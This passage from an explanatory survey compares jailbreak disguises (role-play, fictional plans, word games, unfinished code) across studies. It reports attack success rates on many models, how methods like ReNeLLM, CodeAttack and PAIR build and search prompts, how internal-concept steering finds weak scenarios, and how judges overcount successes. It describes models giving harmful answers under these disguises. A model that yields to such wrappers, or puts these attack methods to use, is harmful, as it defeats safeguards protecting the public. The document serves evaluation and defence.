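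EquaCode was much less effective on Llama-3.1-405B, where it succeeded 17.9% of the time. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong safety training, and most of the other attacks in their comparison did worse on it. In CodeMimicry's tests, EquaCode reached 24% on Claude Sonnet 4 but 84% on its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so size alone does not explain the result. EquaCode's success rate on GPT-5-chat was 84% on AdvBench but only 6% on a sample of 70 requests from HarmBench, so a high score on one collection can be misleading.

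MultiCodeAttack keeps a library of code templates in several languages, favours those that have worked before and rewrites them after each round. Sun and colleagues also used it to request malicious software, and it succeeded 92.5% of the time across 11 models. In that test, its success rate on Llama-2-13B fell from 81% to 41% when it could not rewrite its templates. When used to request harmful text, it succeeded about 98% of the time on each of two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. Reasoning before answering did not protect these models, although it helps models resist simple ciphers.

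CodeMimicry succeeded on 96% of 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-5-chat and 90% against Claude Sonnet 4, the two models that had almost always resisted the original CodeAttack. BreakFun similarly reached 96% on GPT-OSS-20B, where no version of CodeAttack exceeded 9%. Newer training appears to have taught these models to resist a familiar template, but that resistance did not extend to other unfinished programs.

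Adding code to the safety data only partly prevents the attack. Liang and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B on 500 CodeMimicry prompts made from 50 requests, together with 100 harmless code samples. On 50 different requests, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 62%. A larger and more varied dataset might do better. A method called Circuit Breaker, which trains the model's internal states instead of just its replies, lowered the rate to 8%.

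These rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests, so success rates above 90% on those models are unlikely, though a code-based attack could still work on individual requests.

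## Which disguises work best, and on which models?

Each of the four disguises changes a different part of a request, exploits a somewhat different weakness and needs a different ability from the model:

| Wrapper | Can a reader see the request? | What it changes | Main weakness | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Usually, though the wording may be softer | The speaker, or the user's reason for asking | Competing objectives | Stay in character or write a convincing scene |
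| Fictional plan | Usually | The world the plan belongs to, and whose plan it is | Competing objectives | Follow a plot and invent a coherent scheme |
| Word game | Not until the model solves the clues | The words | Mismatched generalisation | Solve the clues and rebuild the sentence |
| Code completion | Sometimes, depending on how the program stores it | The task | Mismatched generalisation, plus a habit of finishing things | Read the program and work out what fills the gap |

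The categories overlap in practice, and the last column limits which models each disguise can fool.

A fair comparison would put the same requests into all four disguises, send them to the same models and judge every answer the same way. The main comparative studies each do only part of this.

### One request, three templates

ReNeLLM's design comes close. Ding and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of the 520 AdvBench requests, using one to six operations in random order, and then check that the result was still harmful. Their program then put the request in one of three templates at random: an unfinished program, a table with an empty column or a story with a missing paragraph. If Claude-2 gave a harmful answer, the program kept the prompt. Otherwise it started again, for up to 20 rounds, though most prompts needed no more than three. The researchers then sent the finished prompts to other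 models.

The paper doesn't give a success rate for each template. Such rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because the search kept whichever combination happened to work for each request. The closest evidence is an ablation that used only the code template:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
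| Misspelt words, no template | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Code template | 95.4% | 14.8% | 62.3% | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Code template and misspelt words | 90.2% | 37.5% | 85.2% | 26.9% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Full method | 86.9% | 58.9% | 90.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 62.8% |

The code template was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, and also rewriting the request lowered the success rate slightly. On Llama-2-7b, the template and the misspellings each worked less than 1% of the time alone, but together they worked 22.7% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the parts of role-play prompts worked far better together than separately. The full method's further gains could come from the other two templates, additional rewriting or the search against Claude-2, which the ablation cannot separate.

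After Ding and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b to refuse harmful requests in the code template, the success rate of the table template fell from 100% to 0%, but the story template still worked 88.1% of the time. The protection probably carried over to the table because a table with an empty column and a program with unfinished steps are both structured forms with gaps. The story template seems to need separate training. Which disguise works best on a model may therefore depend on which ones its developer has already trained it to resist.

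Success also depended on the models' instructions. When Ding and colleagues told GPT-4 only to be useful, a selection of successful ReNeLLM prompts worked 74.7% of the time. When they told it to be safe and useful and to put safety first, the rate fell to 4.9%. The same change lowered Claude-1's rate from 97.8% to 4.1%. The safety instruction did not describe the disguise, so both models must have been able to recognise most of the harmful requests. On GPT-3.5, the prompts still worked 82.1% of the time with the safety instruction. It may have recognised less of the harm or been worse at following the instruction.

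Success also depended on the subject of the request. Requests about physical harm had the lowest success rate on all seven models that Ding and colleagues tested, while those about malware and privacy violations generally had some of the highest. On Claude-2, the rate was 48.3% for physical harm and 76.6% for malware. Ntais's novelist prompts also worked better for hacking than for violence, so a test set with many hacking requests will tend to make any of these attacks look stronger.

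### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Xu and colleagues tested ReNeLLM, CodeAttack and 11 other attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o scored the answers, Llama Guard served as a second judge, and people settled the disagreements.

ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate of the 13 attacks, at 66.6%, and CodeAttack came fourth with 54.6%. Because newer models might have seen HarmBench in training, the researchers repeated the test on nine of the models with requests chosen to overlap with it as little as possible. These are both sets of results:

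| Model | ReNeLLM, HarmBench | ReNeLLM, new requests | CodeAttack, HarmBench | CodeAttack, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.0% | 56% | 49.5% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 86% | 73.0% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.0% | 78% | 58.0% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 44% | 57.5% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.5% | 72% | 56.0% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.0% | 84% | 80.0% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.0% | 66% | 69.5% | 26% |
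| o1-mini | 68.5% | 48% | 33.0% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.5% | 36% | 40.0% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.0% | Not tested | 28.0% | Not tested |

Qwen2.5-Max complied with none of the ReNeLLM requests in the first test but with two-thirds of the new ones. Another attack, LLM-Adaptive, went from 0% to 74% on the same model. Two jumps this large suggest that something went wrong in the first test, so the 0% for ReNeLLM is poor evidence that Qwen2.5-Max could resist it. The 79.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also weak support for a general claim, because the rate fell by more than half on the new requests.

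ReNeLLM's lead over CodeAttack is more reliable, with the higher rate on eight of the ten models in the first test and all nine in the second. That lead doesn't show that stories and tables work better than code, because ReNeLLM uses code as well. It also rewrites the request and searches for a prompt that works, whereas CodeAttack puts the original words into a fixed template.

Another experiment suggests that ReNeLLM's rewriting of requests matters. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B directly on HarmBench, then attacked them again with the same requests. CodeAttack's success rate fell from 56% to 18% on Qwen and from 48% to 26% on Mistral. ReNeLLM's fell less, from 82% to 62% on Qwen and from 85% to 70% on Mistral, probably because its rewritten requests no longer closely resembled those in the training data. On requests outside that data, ReNeLLM's success rate on Mistral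 barely changed, from 86% before the training to 84% after.

Success rates in the benchmark also varied widely by model. Averaged over all 13 attacks, the rate was 16.8% on o1-mini and 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about 62% on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which are also fairly recent. GPTFuzzer, which makes variations on ready-made jailbreak prompts, worked 92.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1.0% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReNeLLM was much more effective than GPTFuzzer on the resistant models, and it was the most successful of the 13 attacks on o1-mini.

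The benchmark has no word game and no purely fictional plan. The closest thing to a word game is CipherChat, which encodes the request and averaged 27.4%. Many groups have tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allows a rough comparison, although their requests and judges differed. On that model, the word game PUZZLED scored 92.3%, much closer to the code-based EquaCode (84%) than to another word game, WordGame+ (37%). How an attacker carries out a disguise may matter as much as the type of disguise.

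### Transfer, cost and stability

An attack success rate leaves out several things that matter to an attacker, and Xu and colleagues added measures for some of them. To measure transfer, they wrote prompts against one model and sent them to another. If α is the success rate on the first model and η is the rate on the second, the transfer ratio is

γ = η / α.

Researchers wrote prompts against four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and then sent them to Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. On these new models, ReNeLLM's prompts worked 32.3% of the time and CodeAttack's worked 18.0% of the time. The ratio of the success rate on a new model to the rate on the original model averaged 0.43 for ReNeLLM and 0.42 for CodeAttack.

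The ratio is less informative for CodeAttack than for ReNeLLM, because CodeAttack uses a fixed template and doesn't adapt its prompts to the first model. A ratio below 1 for CodeAttack mostly indicates that the second group of models was more resistant to it. For ReNeLLM, a low ratio could also mean that the search found prompts suited to one particular model.

A second measure describes how evenly an attack's success is spread over N models:

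CIPA = Σ (α_i / Σ α_j)²,

where α_i is the success rate on model i and the inner sum covers all N models. CIPA stands for "concentration index per attack", and economists use the same calculation to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. With ten models, the score is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. CodeAttack scored 0.11 and ReNeLLM 0.12, so both worked fairly evenly across the ten. ReNeLLM's score would probably have been slightly lower without the doubtful zero on Qwen2.5-Max.

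The researchers counted the tokens that the target model, Llama-3-8B, and any helper models read and wrote during each attack. CodeAttack used the fewest tokens of the 13 attacks, about 890, and took 15 seconds. ReNeLLM used about 5,700 tokens and took 48 seconds because other models had to rewrite the request and check it. LLM-Adaptive used far more than either, about 444,000 tokens, and took 11 minutes.

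The stability measure is the easiest to misread. Xu and colleagues chose 12 questions, two from each of six categories, and attacked each one ten times with newly generated prompts. They describe stability as the standard deviation of an attack's success rates, with a lower value meaning a more stable attack. The published scores for single questions match the standard deviation of ten results counted as 0 or 1, which is

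β = √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of the ten attempts that succeeded. The score is highest, at 0.5, when half the attempts succeed. It is zero when all of them succeed, but also when all of them fail, so a completely useless attack would count as perfectly stable.

ReNeLLM averaged 0.44 and CodeAttack 0.06. CodeAttack scored zero on ten of the 12 questions, meaning that its ten attempts at each either all worked or all failed. ReNeLLM scored at least 0.30 on every question, so some attempts at each worked and others didn't.

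Xu and colleagues treat this instability as a weakness of ReNeLLM, and it is one for an attacker who gets a single attempt. But if the attacker can try again, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of six attempts will succeed 98% of the time. This would explain why ReNeLLM did so much better on GPT-4 when Ding and colleagues allowed it six prompts per request. Repeating CodeAttack would help much less, because if it fails on a question once, it will probably fail on that question every time.

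### Personas, hypotheticals and encoded requests

A more recent comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), separates role-play from other kinds of fiction. Niloy and Rahaman wrote 50 prompts for each of five families and tested them on seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Role-play prompts asked the model to become an unrestricted character, as DAN does. Hypothetical prompts used fictional, educational or "what if" settings. Encoded prompts included simple ciphers, altered spelling and foreign languages, but no word puzzles. The other two families were plain requests and commands to cancel the safety rules.

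These are the shares of answers that a judging model labelled harmful or partly harmful, leaving out the commands to cancel the rules, which averaged 8.0%:

| Model | Plain | Role-play | Hypothetical | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 62% | 94% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 2% | 82% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 6% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 14% | 56% | 56% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 6% | 32% | 62% |
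| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 6% | 26% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| All seven | 7.7% | 14.0% | 53.4% | 62.3% |

Role-play added little on most models, while a hypothetical setting often added a great deal. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, too, a persona alone had the smallest effect and a scenario contributed more. Developers may have trained these models on the famous unrestricted characters, which are easy to collect and recognise.

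Despite the high rates for encoded requests, the judge rated only 7.1% of those answers as fully harmful, and most of the rest were incomplete or came with heavy warnings. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked the judge against human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge was also Phi-4, one of the seven models under test. Since each family had its own 50 prompts, some of the differences between families could come from the requests.

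Larger models tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate, but seven models are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.12). Comparisons between individual models can also depend on how responses are judged. A search for refusal phrases gave success rates of 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% for Llama-3-8B, while the judging model gave 18.4% and 17.2%.

### Finding a model's weak scenarios

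*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared disguises on the same requests. It looked for signs of weaknesses in the hidden states of open-weight models, rather than asking the models to name them.

They first took 200 HarmBench requests and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state h at the end of each one, with and without a given disguise. The average difference gives a direction for that disguise:

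d = (1/200) Σ [h(disguised request i) − h(plain request i)].

They scaled the directions to equal length and added each in turn to the hidden states of 50 plain requests that the model was strongly inclined to refuse. A linear probe then gave a refusal score, with positive values indicating refusal. The average score before any change was 9.4. These are seven of the 12 published results:

| Disguise that supplied the direction | Score afterwards | Change |
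|---|---|---|
| A playwright's villain writes a plan | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| A police officer explains what a villain might do | −2.2 | −11.6 |
| A table with gaps | 3.2 | −6.2 |
| DeepInception's nested story | 3.7 | −5.7 |
| An unfinished Python program | 4.2 | −5.2 |
| An encyclopedia article | 8.1 | −1.3 |
| An answer in two languages | 9.4 | 0.0 |

The two most effective directions both came from a villain's plan with a respectable purpose, either art or public safety. The nested story, the table and the program had similar, smaller effects. This is the most direct comparison of fiction with code, but it covers only one model and measures a score rather than harmful answers. Giving every direction the same length also removes natural differences in strength, so a disguise might do better or worse as an actual prompt. The published list includes only disguises that lowered the score.

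The success rate of actual DeepInception prompts on HarmBench requests varied widely across three small models: 0% on Qwen3.5-9B, 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and 94.5% on Ministral-3-8B.

Peng and colleagues next looked for weaknesses that nobody had specified in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active "concepts" from a large dictionary, in this case one of 65,536. They strengthened one concept at a time while the model read 5,000 harmful requests and calculated the average effect on the refusal score r:

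Δ_i = (1/5,000) Σ [r(x with concept i strengthened) − r(x)].

Most concepts changed the score by well under 1%. The researchers kept the 0.1% of concepts that lowered it most. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the texts that activated it most strongly, described what they had in common and turned the description into a scenario. The researchers then checked that the scenario activated the original concept.

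The three models had different weak points. Ministral's almost all involved code, markup and configuration files. Qwen's came mainly from ordinary web text, such as accounts of a personal crisis, and Llama's were more mixed. Strengthening a single concept could lower the refusal score by about 30% on Llama and Ministral, but by only about 2% on Qwen. Qwen also resisted most of the actual attacks better.

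When the researchers supplied scenarios based on the model's internals to six existing jailbreak methods, the average success rate on one set of requests rose by 18.2 percentage points on Llama, 5.7 on Ministral and 4.4 on Qwen. Scenarios that a language model had invented raised Llama's rate by 12.9 points, so most of Llama's gain didn't depend on looking inside the model. In another test, scenarios based on the concepts that most weakened refusal succeeded 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 68.0% for scenarios based on the concepts that most strengthened it. Choosing concepts by their measured effect on refusal therefore seems to help only a little.

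The scenarios also had mixed effects on commercial models. The researchers added them to PAIR, an attack in which a second model revises the prompt after each failure:

| Scenarios added to PAIR | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Invented by a language model | 15.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| From Qwen | 10.0% | 82.0% | 78.5% |
| From Llama | 15.5% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
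| From Ministral | 49.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Ministral's scenarios more than doubled the success rate on GPT-5, while Qwen's halved it. The invented scenarios made PAIR less effective on all three models. An unsuitable disguise can evidently be less effective than letting the attacking model choose its own approach.

Combining scenarios could also make attacks more effective. Peng and colleagues strengthened concepts in pairs and looked for pairs that lowered the refusal score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Scenarios built from these pairs worked better on the first attempt than single scenarios or random combinations, beating the best alternative by 2.5 to 5.6 points. One combination, which placed the request inside code comments, worked 36.0% of the time on GPT-5 and 14.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 had been much the safer of the two against PAIR without added scenarios,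 so which model is safer depends on the attack.

### The newest models

Most of the models in these comparisons are now old, and developers' own reports suggest that leading models have become considerably harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of the model without the classifiers that protect the public product. In the first, attacking models wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes the test a better measure of resistance to unfamiliar attacks. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

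This comparison favours Astra somewhat, because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Sol's 59% doesn't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for it, because many different prompts can each work on a few requests without any being universal.

The second test lets the attacker adapt over several turns and try repeatedly. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. If the bakery's assistant protected the recipe in 95% of independent attempts, it would protect it in all 20 of 20 attempts only about 36% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those used in training. The tests don't separate role-play from code or word games, so they can't show which disguise remains the most effective.

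Newer models don't always resist jailbreaks better. When testing GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed examples from a standard jailbreak test because all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled them safely. On the harder examples that remained, GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to a real decline, in some cases involving requests for help with illegal activity.

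Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. This claim is narrower than saying that no disguise works, and the result depends partly on classifiers that also block some harmless requests. Outside testing shows a similar improvement across earlier releases. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 jailbreaks from the company's own catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the company lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. 0DIN also quotes Anthropic's view that perfect resistance probably isn't currently possible for any developer.

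People can disagree about whether a model has been jailbroken at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

The clearest results for Google's models come from outside researchers and are less reassuring. In July 2026, FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Peng and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on Gemini 3 Flash about three-quarters of the time without any added scenario. Google has since released newer models, which may be less vulnerable.

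## Are the answers obtained this way any use?

A model can answer a disguised request without giving the attacker anything useful. For example, the bakery's assistant might write a story that includes no measurements. An attack that uses unfinished code can fail in the same way if the assistant fills the empty list with "prepare the mixture" and "bake until done". An attack's success rate therefore depends on whether the judge counts every answer that isn't a refusal or only answers that contain a recipe.

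Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well. Their judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, they calculate

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

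where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the bakery story got 1 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing, the ratings would become 0 and 0.5, and the score would be 0.25.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort answers into five types. In the biscuit example, a "rejective" answer is a refusal, an "irrelevant" one gives the shop's history, an "unhelpful" one gives only the instruction to mix and bake, an "incorrect" one gives the wrong quantities, and a "successful" one gives the recipe. On four older models, ReNeLLM's answers were mostly "unhelpful", so its lead in Xu and colleagues' comparison of 13 attacks is less impressive than it looked. Liu and colleagues also found that judges based on GPT-4 overestimated attack success by an average of 27%.

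### How judges go wrong

A keyword judge searches an answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The method remains in use because it is fast and free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied it to about 215,000 answers, using a list of 30 phrases, and also reported a language model's verdicts. Keyword judges make mistakes in both directions. They would count the vague story as a success, but might count a complete recipe as a failure if it included the words "I cannot stress enough how cold the butter must be".

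Souly and colleagues measured these errors against human ratings of 1,361 answers. Five people rated the answers, which came from four models and 17 jailbreaks, and the researchers took the median on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Average error | Agreement with people on the ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
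| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The last column is a rank correlation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The keyword judge tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. Its leniency therefore distorted the comparison between methods, which is worse than inflating every score equally.

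Attacks that make the model decode something are especially likely to mislead a keyword judge. In the benchmarking study by Nguyen and colleagues, requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword search but 2.7% by StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated translation as the whole task. A word game could fail in the same way if the assistant named the missing word but didn't go on to answer the request.

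Repeated attempts magnify a judge's errors, because one response wrongly marked as a success is enough to count the whole request as successful. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 undisguised requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Every request had at least one success according to the keyword judge, compared with half of them under the StrongREJECT criteria. One of the researchers put the figure at about 42% after an informal reading.

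The difference is also large for wrappers. For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave to eight kinds of attack, including CodeAttack and DeepInception, after removing those with refusal phrases. People judged only 73 of them, or 22%, to be complete and relevant answers to the original question. Fewer than half of the answers that passed the CodeAttack paper's judging prompt were among these 73. But the researchers ran that prompt with GPT-4o mini rather than the original GPT-4, and their standard is strict, since a dangerous but incomplete answer counts as a failure.

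The choice of judging model matters as well as the criteria. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, StrongREJECT found only about a quarter of the 73 successes. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false successes, was 37.5%. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B instead and obtained an F1 score of 85.0% on the same answers. JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores each one, was the most accurate of the six judges in Mu's comparison. It wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed answers as successes.

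As another precaution, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies rate the answer as genuinely harmful.

### Checking answers against a list

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, replace the judge's general impression with a checklist for each question. Their benchmark has 200 harmful questions, most of them rewritten from six older collections. Each has a guideline listing the things a useful answer must name and the actions it must explain, with an average of 4.3 points per question. A language model checks which points appear in the answer, and

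score = points found / points on the list.

A guideline for the biscuit might require the unusual flour, the quantities, the resting time and the oven temperature. An answer with only the flour and the temperature would score 50%. The attack success rate is the average score over all the questions.

The researchers tested ten attacks on up to five models. Some had published success rates above 90%, but the best of them, an automated search called AutoDAN, reached 29.5% on the 180 core questions, and only on two Llama models. DeepInception averaged 8.7% across the five models, from 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attack called DRA, which makes the model reconstruct a disguised question, averaged 12.4%. The answers it produced were often mainly about the reconstruction instead of the harmful content, much like the translations in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

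The checklist wrongly accepts far fewer failed answers than a keyword search does. Among failed answers that only rephrased the question, the checklist passed 5.2% and the keyword search 87.6%. For garbled text, the figures were 3.6% and 74.2%. Two experts who labelled 700 examples agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. They agreed with the main judging model 97.1% and 94.9% of the time.

The fall from 90% to 30% still overstates how wrong the earlier papers were. A model that gave half of the points on every question would score 50% on this scale, while a yes-or-no judge might record 100%. The questions also differ, and the researchers chose ones that the target models refused when asked plainly. They scored only the first 512 tokens of each answer. They cite evidence that this is enough for stable results, but the cutoff could lower the score of a nested story that reaches the scheme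 in its last layer, or a quiz that puts the harmful question at the end.

Older judges may even have scored some stories too low. According to the same study, DeepInception's answers contain so much irrelevant plot that judging models can miss the harmful details, and disclaimers in the answers to other attacks have a similar effect. Long narratives can therefore make scores too high or too low, depending on the judge.

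### The jailbreak tax

Some useless answers come from models that could have done better if asked plainly. Souly and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks themselves make models less capable, and tested this in two ways. They disguised 313 harmful requests with each of 37 jailbreaks and gave them to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Since Dolphin answers willingly, any difference in answer quality between jailbreaks should come from their effect on its ability. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers. There were exceptions, such as PAIR, which got specific and convincing answers to harmful requests.

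Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then used eight types of jailbreak to make them answer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on the model's existing safety training, rewording school mathematics problems so that they involved bombs or drugs. As a control, they reworded the same problems with unicorns and potions. They define the tax as

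tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If the bakery's assistant normally converts 90% of measurements correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is a third.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. PAIR cut accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 92%, while "many-shot" prompts, which show the model a long series of examples, reduced it little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku the largest loss was 26%. How often a jailbreak worked had no clear relation to how much it reduced accuracy. Larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, and harder problems did not consistently increase the loss.

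The difference in tasks may explain why PAIR did well in Souly and colleagues' tests but poorly on mathematics. PAIR rewrites the prompt, and an open-ended request can survive some rewriting, but a mathematics problem has no correct answer if the rewrite drops a number. Part of the tax may therefore come from damage to the question rather than to the model's reasoning. This is probably not the whole explanation, because TAP, a related attack, reduced accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest problems even though the researchers had told its rewriting model to preserve the essential information.

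### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, challenges the idea that the jailbreak tax offers much protection. The study tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and nine used role-play, planted instructions, optimised strings and similar techniques. The questions came from five multiple-choice tests of harmless science, chiefly biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

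These are the averages over the five tests, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy when jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

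Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking was more accurate on every test than Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak.

Losses from role-play and planted instructions fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, then stayed in single digits, while losses from complex ciphers shrank more gradually. The stronger models had effectively mastered Base64 and Morse code, but a few elaborate ciphers still caused substantial losses in all of them. Decoding errors seem to be the reason, because in a check of answers from three models, accuracy was closely related to whether the model had decoded the question correctly (r = 0.79).

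Jailbreaks that added more text usually lowered scores more, both among ciphers and among other techniques. Scores also fell more on tests that required more reasoning. The average loss was 12.0% on a test mostly of recall and 21.8% on the test where reasoning helped most. Even with maximum thinking, Opus 4.6's score on a test about planning DNA cloning fell from 97.0% to 73.2%.

The multiple-choice format probably makes the losses look smaller. A model that cannot decode the question can still guess, and in five of the ten ways of asking, it was shown the answer choices in plain text after it had reasoned. Someone who wants a recipe would have no such choices to give it. In a preliminary test without answer choices, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful used tools to work through open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, and all but one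 of them, including those without ciphers, lowered it by more than 10%. The 40% figure is also uncertain, because the model repeatedly stopped using the ciphers it was supposed to use.

The tax may have more than one cause, which would help explain why the results for Llama and Claude differ. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for each question and may distort the question in a way that a larger target model cannot undo. The jailbreaks in the Anthropic study mostly use fixed templates from which the original question can be recovered, so the answers should suffer less when the model is better at decoding and following instructions. The studies also used models from different companies and generations, and neither study isolates these causes.

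### Which disguises should cost most

No study has directly compared the tax for the four wrappers, but these results suggest an order. Word games should demand the most effort, because the model has to solve the clues before it can start on the answer. They should usually demand less than a full cipher, though, since most of the sentence remains readable. Code completion should be nearly as demanding as word games when the program scrambles the request, and much less so when the request is in plain words.

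Role-play should take the least effort, since the question is usually readable and a strong model can easily stay in character. A fictional plan is also easy to read, though several layers of story add text and instructions to follow.

Stories have a different weakness that a more capable model may not fix, since it can write a good scene and still leave out what the attacker wanted. It can also complete a program without including that information if the program's list accepts any text. An attacker can ask for more detail, but a more explicit request may make the model drop its character, as happened in Collu and colleagues' tests.

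## What in the scaffolding gives the request away?

A wrapper helps a request get past a model's safety training, but it also gives a detector much more text to examine. A customer can ask the bakery's assistant for the recipe in about a dozen words. Someone who wraps the same question in a novelist's crisis or an unfinished program sends a hundred words or more, of a kind that the bakery's customers rarely write. A detector may therefore be able to flag the message as unusual without working out what the sender wants.

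The case that wrappers are easy to spot rests on four traces:

- The wrapper often stays the same, word for word, while the request inside it changes.
- The prompt contains a puzzle or a program for no apparent reason. Someone who wants to know how the bakery makes its biscuits has no need to hide the word "biscuit" behind clues or to store the question in a queue.
- The prompt asks for more practical detail than its stated purpose needs. A story about a stolen recipe needs a thief and some suspense, but it can do without the oven temperature.
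- The prompt gives orders about the reply, such as not to refuse or not to add warnings.

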